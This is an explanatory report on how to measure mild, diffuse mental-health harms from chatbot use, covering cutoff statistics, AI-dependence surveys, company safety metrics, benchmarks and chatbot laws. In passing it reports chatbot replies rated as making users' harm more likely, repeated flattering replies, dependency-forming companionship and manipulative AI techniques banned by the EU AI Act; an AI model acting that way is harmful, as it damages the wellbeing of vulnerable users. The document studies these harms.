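At the median, $\phi(c)$ is 0.399 and $p$ is 0.5, which gives 0.159/0.25 = 0.64. Even the best possible cutoff wastes 36% of the sample: if 1,000 people take part, 360 of them might as well have stayed at home. The efficiency is 0.34 for the 10% cutoff and 0.016 for the 0.15% cutoff. (Dividing 1,570 by these gives about 4,590 and 98,700, a little more than in the table. The formula assumes a tiny shift, whereas a shift of 0.10 SD brings the cutoff into a noticeably thicker part of the curve.)

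*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) popularised the finding that splitting one of two normally distributed measures at its mean multiplies their correlation by 0.798. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study that needed 84 people without the split would need 133 with it. Splitting at 1 SD above the mean raises the required sample size by about 130% compared with not splitting.

Splitting both measures is worse than splitting one, as when a researcher sorts chatbot users into "heavy" and "light" and also into "depressed" and "not depressed". MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, calculate that splitting both measures at the median reduces a correlation of 0.40 to 0.26. In a study of 50 people, the chance of detecting the correlation falls from 84% to 45%.

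All of this assumes normal (bell-shaped) scores, which real questionnaires only approximate. Cohen estimated that the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, and thought that distributions lopsided enough to reverse the result were uncommon in the social sciences. Questionnaires about chatbot dependence could be an exception, because many people answer "never". Even lopsided scores don't require a cutoff, though, because a rank-based test such as the Mann–Whitney test uses the order of everyone's scores and is about 95% as efficient as an ordinary comparison of averages even when the scores are normal.

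### Why researchers still use cutoffs in analysis

MacCallum and colleagues checked 958 articles published in three leading psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found that 110 had split at least one measure into two categories, but only 22 of those included a reason for doing so.

Chance can easily make a correlation look stronger after a measure is split, and some researchers take the increase as evidence that the split removed noise. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.10, a median split increased the observed correlation in 4,126 of 10,000 samples, although it always weakens the true one. Splitting is more tempting when researchers can try several cutoffs and keep the one with the most striking result. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, warn that choosing a cutoff this way exaggerates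 the difference between groups and runs a high risk of a false positive.

*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes an analysis of 21,435 randomised medical trials, 66% of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Erik and two fellow statisticians conclude that researchers recruit more people to make up for the information lost by using yes-or-no outcomes, but not enough to recover it. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of the yes-or-no outcomes were not cut from a score, and trials that count deaths may differ from trials that measure pain in many other ways.

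A better objection, from a reader's comment on that post, is that a treatment can change the spread of scores without changing the average. Suppose a chatbot makes half its users 0.3 SD less lonely and the other half 0.3 SD lonelier. The average doesn't change, so a trial that compares only averages will miss the effect no matter how many people it enrolls. But the share above the 10% cutoff rises to 11.0%. The sample sizes in the table therefore hold only if the chatbot affects everyone about equally. Researchers can test for changes in both the average and the spread if they have kept the scores, but they can't tell the two apart if they have kept only the number of people above the cutoff.

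### Where the cutoff of 10 came from

To choose a clinical cutoff, researchers give the same people a questionnaire and a diagnostic interview. For each possible cutoff, they calculate the sensitivity (the share of people with the diagnosis who score at or above it) and the specificity (the share of people without the diagnosis who score below it). They often pick the cutoff with the highest sum of the two. In the first validation study of the PHQ-9, a cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, according to *Sex differences in type of exercise associated with depression*.

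Choosing a cutoff by adding the missed-case rate to the false-alarm rate treats a percentage point of either as equally bad. A clinic with empty appointment slots might prefer a lower cutoff, and one with a long waiting list might prefer a higher one.

How well a cutoff works also depends on the interview it is compared with and on the patients. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* cites a pooled analysis in which a cutoff of 10 caught only 67% to 75% of the people identified as depressed by fully structured interviews, which follow a fixed script. *The validity and reliability of the PHQ-9 on screening of depression* reports a best cutoff of 5 for neurology patients, with a sensitivity of 91.2%. A cutoff of 10 would have missed nearly half of the depressed patients in that group. *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*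 reports a best cutoff of 8 for older people in rural China. Some of this variation is probably due to chance.

In this procedure, the researchers look for the score that best reproduces an interviewer's yes-or-no judgment, without asking at what score people begin to suffer.

### Illness and impairment below the cutoff

*Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version*, a study of 1,731 pregnant women in Pakistan, reports how many women in each band of PHQ-9 scores were diagnosed with depression by interview.

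| PHQ-9 score | Women | Diagnosed with depression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 5–9 | 304 | 19 | 6.3% |
| 10–14 | 314 | 202 | 64% |
| 15–19 | 187 | 160 | 86% |
| 20–27 | 71 | 68 | 96% |

These figures support using the cutoff to find patients. The share with a diagnosis rises sharply between the 5–9 band and the 10–14 band, and only 24 of the 454 depressed women scored below 10. Still, women scoring 5 to 9 were about ten times as likely to have depression as women scoring 0 to 4, so differences below the cutoff are informative too. A chatbot that raised many people's scores from 3 to 6 would matter even if nobody reached 10.

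Diagnosis is also narrower than impairment. Someone with a score of 7 may sleep badly, put off work and cancel on friends without meeting the criteria for depression. The Pakistani figures can't show how common that is, because the interview gave only a yes-or-no result too. Finding out would take a graded measure of functioning, like the one used for ADHD.

### How a line produced 17% and 24%

A widely repeated statistic about dependence on AI is highly sensitive to its cutoff. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, reported that 17.14% of 3,843 Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI in one survey and 24.19% in the next. The surveys ran in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022, largely before the release of ChatGPT, and "AI" included voice assistants such as Siri. (The paper's definition also mentions ERNIE Bot, which Baidu launched only in 2023, so either the wording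 or the dates can't be quite right.) The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method behind them is instructive.

The students rated five statements, adapted from questionnaires on smartphone addiction, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Huang and colleagues counted everyone with an average above 2 as dependent. Presumably 2 meant "disagree" and 3 meant "agree", so a student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would have averaged 2.2 and been counted as dependent.

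The paper also gives the share of students reporting each symptom. In the spring this ranged from 9.35%, for harm to studies and relationships, to 15.73%, for loss of control. The headline figure of 17.14% is higher than any of them. Requiring all five symptoms would have limited the spring prevalence to at most 9.35%, while requiring only one would have made it at least 15.73%. The corresponding limits for the autumn are 14.08% and 19.91%. The same spring questionnaires could therefore have produced a headline figure below 10% or above 15%, depending on the rule, and the data give no reason to prefer either rule.

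The average dependence score rose from 1.52 to 1.70 on the four-point scale, or about 0.27 SD. This describes the change without a cutoff and sounds much less alarming than a 41% rise in cases. The students reported more dependence in the autumn by either measure, but the cause can't be determined from the surveys without a comparison group.

Readers who see only the percentages can easily misunderstand them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* presents the 17% and 24% as the shares of adolescents who show signs of reliance on AI companions, which it defines as habitual use in place of human interaction. But Huang and colleagues asked about AI in general, and a student could meet their criterion without using AI in place of human interaction.

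Huang and colleagues used the full scores in their mental health analysis. Students who were more depressed in the spring tended to be more dependent in the autumn, after allowing for their earlier dependence (a standardised coefficient of 0.104). The coefficient for dependence predicting later depression was 0.018, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, so the study is evidence against a large effect of dependence on later depression but does not rule out a small one.

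### Deciding with a line and measuring without one

Cutoffs are useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a doctor prescribes a drug or a chatbot company shows a user a helpline number. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* suggests that clinicians find research in categories easier to follow because their own decisions are categorical. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* adds that established categories make a study comparable with earlier ones. Another reader of Erik's post recalls a development economist who agreed that full scores were more informative, but said that policymakers responded only to familiar thresholds such as low birth weight. A minister can more easily use "two more people in every hundred are severely lonely" than "loneliness rose by 0.10 SD".

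Some outcomes really are categories. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, a critique of sorting patients into responders and non-responders, allows that it can be natural to classify people as cured or not cured, or as alive or dead. A suicide attempt is an event, and investigators should count it as one. If chatbot dependence turns out to be a hybrid, with many people at zero and the rest spread along a scale, two analyses would make sense. For outcomes such as migraines, Erik suggests comparing the share of people who have any, then the number among those who do.

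None of this requires researchers to measure harm in cases. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, accepts that decisions need categories but points out that statistical analysis does not. As one commenter on Erik's post puts it, a track coach who has to pick or reject each runner doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that reads only "fast" or "slow". If researchers need groups for a table, Altman and Royston note that four or five groups lose much less information than two. Choosing a cutoff for action is a separate decision that can be made after the measurement is done.

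Researchers can estimate what share of each group lies beyond a cutoff without first sorting people into cases and non-cases. The distributional method calculates these shares from the averages and spread of the full scores. *DistdichoR a R Package for the distributional dichotomisation of continuous outcomes* (Sauzet, 2018) provides software for it. In the loneliness trial, 1,570 people per arm would be enough to establish the shift of 0.10 SD, and the researchers could then tell the minister that it corresponds to a rise from 10% to 11.9%. The accuracy of these percentages depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. That assumption is fairly safe at the 10% cutoff, where a trial of this size would have more than 150 people per arm to check it against. At the 0.15% cutoff there would be only two or three, so anyone who wants to know about the rarest and worst cases still has to count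 them.

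## What current safety metrics and laws count

Companies and lawmakers have so far mostly counted the rarest and worst cases. The best-known counts come from OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes how ChatGPT handles users in distress. OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users the month before, so 0.01% of users is about 80,000 people.

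### What OpenAI's percentages are percentages of

The figures in the post have several different denominators.

| Figure | Out of | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 0.01% | Messages | The same |
| 0.15% | Users active in a given week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent |
| 0.05% | Messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
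| 0.15% | Users active in a given week | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
| 0.03% | Messages | The same |
| 97%, up from 50% | Replies in over 1,000 hard test conversations | Replies that complied with OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance |
| 71–77% | Clinicians' ratings of replies | Agreement on whether a reply was desirable |

With 800 million users, the first figure comes to 560,000 people a week, and each of the two 0.15% figures comes to 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

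The share of users affected in a week does not determine the share affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, a small group with a lasting problem. If a completely different 0.15% did so each week, the yearly share would be 7.8%, or about one user in 13, each affected for a single week.

The message figures roughly indicate how often attached users' messages show their attachment. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages (0.03/0.15) would show it. If they sent ten times as many, which is plausible, about one in 50 would. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't.

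### What "emotional reliance" leaves out

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This strict definition works like a cutoff, so people who are somewhat more attached than they were last year still count as healthily engaged.

It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve attachment. Someone can stay up an hour too late with a chatbot every night, or stop going to a weekly quiz, without feeling much attachment to the software. OpenAI can also find only what shows up in conversations. Ruth, the invented user who became two points lonelier in a year, sees her friends a little less but has no reason to tell ChatGPT, so she would be counted among the other 99.85%.

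### Why a compliant reply is not a good outcome

The rise from 50% to 97% describes the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI tested the August and October 2025 versions of its model on a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and an automated grader checked the replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the metric "not_unsafe", meaning the model produced nothing that the company's policy disallows.

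OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it lowers the old model's score. A student who resits only the questions she got wrong will probably do better the second time, even if she is guessing. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

On the test conversations, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. Other estimates of the improvement are smaller. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies about emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real traffic, and clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 42% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians used a different baseline, so the results don't contradict each other, but the largest improvement comes from the automated grader and the smallest from the clinicians.

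The clinicians also disagreed on about a quarter of the replies. How serious that is depends on how often they approved. Kappa is a statistic that sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If each clinician approved half the replies, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair". A score of 97% therefore means that the model follows the company's written rules, but not that clinicians would approve of 97% of its replies.

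A reply that every clinician approved of might still not help the user. In one of OpenAI's examples of good behaviour, a user says they prefer talking to AIs to talking to people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The compliance score would be the same whether the user then rang a friend, felt told off, or spent another hour answering the question.

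### The arithmetic of rare signs

Nobody can read the conversations of 800 million people, so a company needs a classifier, a program that flags users whose messages show certain signs. OpenAI's post doesn't give error rates for its classifier. Suppose a classifier for heavy attachment has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

Of every 100,000 users, 150 are heavily attached (0.15%), and the classifier flags 135 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850, or about 999 people. That makes 1,134 flagged users, or 1.13% of the total, and the share who are correctly flagged is

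$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.0015}{0.90 \times 0.0015 + 0.01 \times 0.9985} \approx 0.12$$

So about 88% of the flags are wrong, and a company that reported the flagged share without correcting it would overstate the problem more than sevenfold. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease and accepting some false positives in order to catch enough real cases.

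If the error rates are known, they can be corrected for:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this correctly gives 0.15%. If the rate is really 0.9%, the true share implied by the same flags is 0.26%, and if it is 1.1%, the share is 0.04%. An uncertainty of a tenth of a percentage point either way therefore produces a sevenfold range. Experts would have to check about 40,000 unaffected users to know the false-alarm rate that precisely.

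A cheaper method is to have the experts check a random 1,000 of the flagged users. They would confirm about 12%, plus or minus two points, so the company would know that it had correctly flagged between 0.11% and 0.16% of all users. It still wouldn't know how many heavily attached users it had missed. The experts would also need to agree on which users count as heavily attached, whereas the 71–77% agreement was about the chatbot's replies.

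Sample size is hardly a problem at this scale, since chance alone would move a count of 1.2 million by only about 2,000 either way. It would matter in a university trial that compared such small shares, and it does matter when OpenAI tries a new model on a small group of users before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that these early measurements have wide error bars because undesired replies are so rare. The measurements suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant handled emotional reliance worse than its predecessor, but with low statistical confidence.

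Comparisons over time are harder. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that future figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. The August version of GPT-5 received a compliance score of 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October addendum and 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 addendum, published 16 days later. OpenAI had said that the new tests might evolve. Comparing the old model's score in the first document with the new model's score in the second would give the wrong size for the improvement.

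Prevalence can also change without anyone feeling different. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If none of the extra 100 million users had heightened attachment, the share would fall from 0.15% to 0.13%, even though the same 1.2 million people were still attached. A new model that discouraged declarations of affection could also lower the figure, because attached users might stop typing them.

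### Risk that builds over a conversation

In 2026 OpenAI began to test for risk that no single message reveals. For example, a question about medicine doses may become alarming if the same person wrote about wanting to die an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to make such connections within a conversation. A separate model helps connect different conversations by writing "safety summaries", short factual notes that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns.

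OpenAI reported that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI's post doesn't include the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The method could in principle track a slow change, such as a user mentioning friends less each month, but OpenAI restricted it to acute danger.

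OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the August model update, includes results on emotional reliance. A simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes, and a grader checks every reply instead of only the last. The share of replies that complied with policy on emotional reliance fell from 98.9% for the previous model to 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On self-harm, it fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

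A score per reply looks better than a score per conversation. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the rules, 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one violation, and at 1.1% the figure would be 20%. (Violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the real shares would be lower.)

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses the stricter unit, a multi-turn conversation that passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, the model passed 60% of these conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to its product) and 94% with the one used on Anthropic's website. On single messages about the same subject, it scored 99.3% without a system prompt. These figures can't be ranked against OpenAI's because the two companies wrote different tests and chose different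 units.

The mental health tests in Anthropic's card cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In conversations about eating, reviewers noticed that the model had become less likely to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. This change is related to reliance, but Anthropic reported it as an observation without a score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, includes emotional reliance among six categories of tests for users under 18 and reports better scores than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI's rule for users of all ages is that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. Like the other cards, this one reports on the model's behavior, not on whether the teenagers who use the model are lonelier.

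### Benchmarks of chatbot replies

Researchers outside the companies have also built tests. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) began with 18 reported cases in which chatbot use had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They had GPT-5 rewrite each case for users of different ages, sexes and incomes, which produced 2,160 scenarios. The simulated users got worse in stages taken from clinical models of each condition. For addiction, the stages ran from excessive use to failed attempts to quit to chronic dependence.

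Four language models replied to every scenario, and a fifth, GPT-5-mini, rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Of the 139,808 replies it rated, it classified 53% as making further harm less likely, 10% as neutral and 37% as making it more likely.

The 37% is not the share of troubled users whom chatbots harm, because the scenarios came from known disasters and the researchers wanted to find where models fail. One of the four models, Sao10K Euryale, is far less widely used than ChatGPT. The figure also doesn't measure change in real people, since the user's decline was scripted and "worsens" was the judge's forecast. The researchers withheld the earlier conversation from the judge to keep each rating independent, but this hides any harm that comes from repetition, such as when a tenth flattering reply in a row does harm that the first would not.

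Morrin's argument in *JMIR Mental Health* centres on this problem. Many safety tests grade the final message of a short script, often about five turns long, while real spirals can take hundreds of exchanges. A grader who checked each message separately would miss the less obvious harms Morrin describes, such as compulsive use, because they can occur without an unsafe reply.

Some benchmarks test longer conversations, though CounselBench mostly grades single counselling replies. Psychosis-bench uses 12-turn scenarios and scores each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it confirms a delusion and how far it enables harm. SIM-VAIL has 30 scenarios of up to ten turns, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, with one of six things a user might want, such as dependence. All of its simulated users start with a vulnerability. Morrin also wants tests of users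 with no apparent vulnerability, a group that would include most of the people whom diffuse harm could affect.

Morrin argues that longer transcripts would not be enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strong their urge to continue is, and later how they slept, as well as linking donated transcripts to health records. The article is mainly about delusions and crises, and it contains an argument and a research plan but no new data on how often harm builds up this way. But the objection to transcripts applies more strongly to diffuse harm, since a person who is slightly lonelier has even less reason to write anything unusual.

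### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban in Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them, another person or a group. A parallel ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm condition.

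A two-point rise in one woman's loneliness score would be hard to call significant harm. But the Act's introductory text covers harms that accumulate over time, so a small weekly effect that eventually ruined someone's social life could qualify. Article 5 also mentions harm to groups, but it doesn't specify whether a slight harm to each of ten million people is a significant harm to the group. Even if the harm were significant, the ban on manipulation wouldn't cover a chatbot that made people lonelier just by being pleasant company, without manipulating them.

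California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has no such threshold, but it requires companies to count only the crisis referral notices they issue. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a notice that refers them to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices they issued and describe their protocols. The report may include "only the information listed", so a company that had measured its users' loneliness could not include the result.

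The count will be hard to interpret. A total of 200,000 notices could mean 200,000 people each saw one, or 10,000 people each saw 20. Operators don't have to report their number of users, so readers can't convert the total into a rate. The total will also rise if an operator gets better at spotting distress. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods" but, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

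An earlier version of the law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to submit to independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law contains none of these requirements.

California does regulate ordinary use by children. SB 243 requires a default break reminder at least every three hours when the operator knows the user is a minor. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further child-protection bills in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. Rules like these apply whether or not a child meets a clinical threshold. But they don't measure anything, so the state will need other evidence to find out whether shorter sessions leave children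 better off.

### Why they started with severe cases

OpenAI explained in the October post that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. Depression is common too, but the company considered its most acute form already covered by its work on suicide. The clinicians it consulted supported these priorities. In May 2026, OpenAI added that it wanted ChatGPT to recognise danger without overreacting in ordinary conversations. This is a real constraint because even a good classifier produces many false alarms.

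Deaths created the pressure for California's SB 243. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill, campaigned for it with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. A death gives legislators an identifiable person to protect, and companies can immediately refer someone to a crisis line, but they have no equivalent notice for a user who has become slightly lonelier.

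These are good reasons for dealing with emergencies first, but weaker reasons for measuring nothing else, since a company could send a short questionnaire to a random sample of its users without taking anyone off suicide prevention. Under OpenAI's reasoning about depression, suicide work covers the acute form, but the mild form has no measure. In May, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity as examples of where it might extend its methods for detecting slow-building risk.

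## Choosing scales that register mild change

A company that wanted to survey its users would have to decide which harm to look for, which scale to measure it with, what period the questions should cover and how often to ask them. If it chose a familiar scale before deciding on the harm, the scale might not register the change that prompted the survey.

Ruth, the invented user, changed in loneliness, mood and time with friends, and no single scale covers all three.

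### Scales of mood, loneliness and social contact

For these outcomes researchers can use questionnaires that are much older than today's chatbots.

| Scale | What it measures | Items | Range | Period covered | First intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, full | Loneliness | 20 | 20–80 | None fixed | Students, later adults generally |
| UCLA, short (ULS-8) | Loneliness | 8 | 8–32 | None fixed | Students |
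| UCLA, very short | Loneliness | 3 | 3–9 | None fixed | Older adults in telephone surveys |
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 9 | 0–27 | Two weeks | Patients in primary care |
| GAD-7 | Anxiety | 7 | 0–21 | Two weeks | Patients in primary care |
| PHQ-4 | Depression and anxiety | 4 | 0–12 | Two weeks | Patients in primary care |
| WHO-5 | Well-being | 5 | 0–100 after rescaling | Two weeks | Patients and the general public |
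| Lubben (LSNS-6) | Social network | 6 | 0–30 | About a month | Older adults |
| Life satisfaction | Overall rating of one's life | 1 | 0–10 | "Nowadays" or similar | National surveys |

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) used the eight-item UCLA scale and the Lubben scale in a four-week trial with 981 adults. Kirk and colleagues used both scales, along with the WHO-5 and the PHQ-4, in their month-long experiment.

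Ruth filled in the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. The three-item version takes less than a minute, but it has only six steps between its lowest and highest scores, and many people give the lowest answer to all three questions. In an average over thousands of people, the coarse steps aren't a serious problem, but the cluster of people at the lowest score is, because their scores can't show an improvement or a very small worsening.

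The Lubben scale would probably miss what happened to Ruth, even though it looks like the obvious choice for detecting displacement of friends. Its questions are about how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. The possible answers are none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. If Ruth used to see four friends every week and now sees the same four every fortnight, all her answers stay the same. It would be better to ask how many hours she spent with other people in the past week. Researchers can measure changes in sleep in a similar way, by asking when people went to bed and got up.

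The WHO-5 helps detect mild change because all its items describe positive feelings, such as being cheerful and in good spirits. A person with no symptoms of depression can still feel cheerful less often than last year. A single life-satisfaction question also covers the whole range from misery to contentment, though one answer is noisier than the sum of several.

The period a scale asks about should match the gap between surveys. Fang and colleagues gave the Lubben scale every week, but a question about monthly contact can hardly register a change over one week. The PHQ-9 has a milder version of the same problem because it asks about the past two weeks, so surveys a week apart overlap by a week. Kirk and colleagues used different intervals for different outcomes. Participants rated how likeable the AI was after every conversation, reported their sadness at ending conversations once a week,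 and filled in the mental health scales before and after the month.

Asking more often lets researchers average several answers, which cancels some of the random error, but people get bored, drop out or start repeating their earlier answers. Frequent questions about loneliness might even make someone dwell on it.

### What one question can reveal

Adding up a questionnaire's answers treats every question as equally useful for everyone. Item response theory drops that assumption and describes each question separately, by two numbers. Severity is the level of the trait at which half of people agree with the item. Discrimination is how steeply agreement rises around that level. If $\theta$ is a person's loneliness in SDs from the average, $b$ the severity and $a$ the discrimination, the chance of agreeing is

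$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If the yes-or-no statement "There is nobody I can turn to" has a severity of 2 and a discrimination of 2, half of the people who are 2 SD lonelier than average would agree with it. Among people of average loneliness, $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 1.8%, would agree.

An item is most useful for telling people apart where their answers are hardest to predict. Statisticians measure this by the item's information:

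$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,[1-P(\theta)]$$

The table compares the severe item with a milder one, "I would like more company", which has the same discrimination but a severity of 0. (The numbers are invented.)

| Loneliness (SD from average) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe item: share agreeing | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Severe item: information | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Mild item: share agreeing | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
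| Mild item: information | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For a person of average loneliness, the mild item carries 14 times as much information as the severe one. Nearly everyone at that level has somebody to turn to, and still would if they became slightly lonelier, so almost all of them would answer "no" to the severe item both before and after the change.

Suppose everyone in a trial starts at average loneliness and a chatbot makes one arm lonelier by 0.2 SD, which is Ruth's change if the SD is 10 points. Agreement with the severe item would rise from 1.8% to 2.7%, and agreement with the mild item from 50% to 60%. Detecting the shift would take about 4,600 people per arm with the severe item and about 395 with the mild one, by the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions.

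Adding severe items is a poor way to register mild change. The information from separate items adds up, and the typical error in a person's estimated level is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For an average person, ten severe items give an error of 1.2 SD, which is worse than the typical error of 1 SD from guessing that everyone is average. Ten mild items give an error of about 0.3 SD. These errors are reversed for someone who is 2 SD lonelier than average, so a clinic and a population survey may sensibly choose different questions.

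Questionnaire items usually have four or five possible answers, and each step up reflects a different level of severity. On the PHQ-9, someone with fairly mild depression may report being tired on "several days", whereas frequent thoughts of being better off dead are rare except in severe depression. Among mildly affected people, a few items therefore account for most of the change in total score. Anyone designing a survey of ordinary chatbot users should check that the scale includes items that change at mild levels.

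### Item banks and dimensional systems

PROMIS, a set of health questionnaires developed with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, applies item response theory. Its developers gave large pools of questions to many people and estimated each question's severity and discrimination. A computer can then choose questions near a respondent's level, so someone who reports no sadness gets a milder question next, and someone who reports a lot gets a more severe one. People who answer different questions still receive scores on the same scale.

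On most PROMIS scales, 50 is the average of a reference population, often US adults, and 10 points is one SD, so a shift of 0.2 SD is two points. PROMIS has separate item banks for depression, anxiety, sleep disturbance and social isolation, among others, and most of the questions about distress cover the past seven days. The depression bank consists largely of statements about feeling worthless, hopeless or sad, so it separates mild from severe distress much better than it separates contented people from slightly less contented ones. Adaptive testing can't fix this because it only selects from items already in the bank.

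HiTOP, the dimensional alternative to diagnosis, is useful because it groups problems that tend to occur together. Hoy, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the molecular genetic, genomic, brain structural, and brain functional correlates*, describe the kind of evidence behind such systems. Depression, anxiety and phobias group together on an "internalising" dimension, and substance use and aggression on an "externalising" one. The dimensions also correlate, which suggests a general tendency towards mental ill health, though what that tendency consists of is still disputed.

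HiTOP's self-report questionnaire has hundreds of items, too many for a weekly survey of chatbot users. But HiTOP's structure gives researchers reason to expect that a chatbot that slightly raised depression would also slightly raise anxiety, and that the two increases would partly reflect the same effect.

### Floors and random error

A floor effect occurs when many people already have the lowest possible score. Scales of chatbot dependence have this problem badly. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants first answered the questions about the chatbot after a week of using it. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with an SD of 0.73. Problematic use averaged 1.20, with an SD of 0.35. (The paper gives the top of that second scale as 5 in some places and 4 in another, but the floor is 1 either way.)

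The problematic-use scale has 11 items, so an average of 1.20 means a typical participant's answers were only about two steps above the minimum in total. If a chatbot made such people less dependent, their scores could barely fall. A person could also go from no dependence to a trace of it and still choose the lowest answer on every item. The first measurement came after a week of use, so the comparison leaves out any change during that week.

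The other obstacle is random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. Researchers estimate it by checking how well the items agree with each other (Cronbach's alpha) or by giving the questionnaire twice and correlating the results (test–retest reliability). Alpha can be misleadingly high when the items repeat the same question in slightly different words.

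Reliability also depends on who answers. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) introduced the seven-item Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). Four items measure "attachment anxiety" towards AI, a strong need for its affection and reassurance. Alpha for those items was 0.90 in a pilot study with 63 people but 0.69 in the main study with 242. The correlation between answers a month apart was also 0.69.

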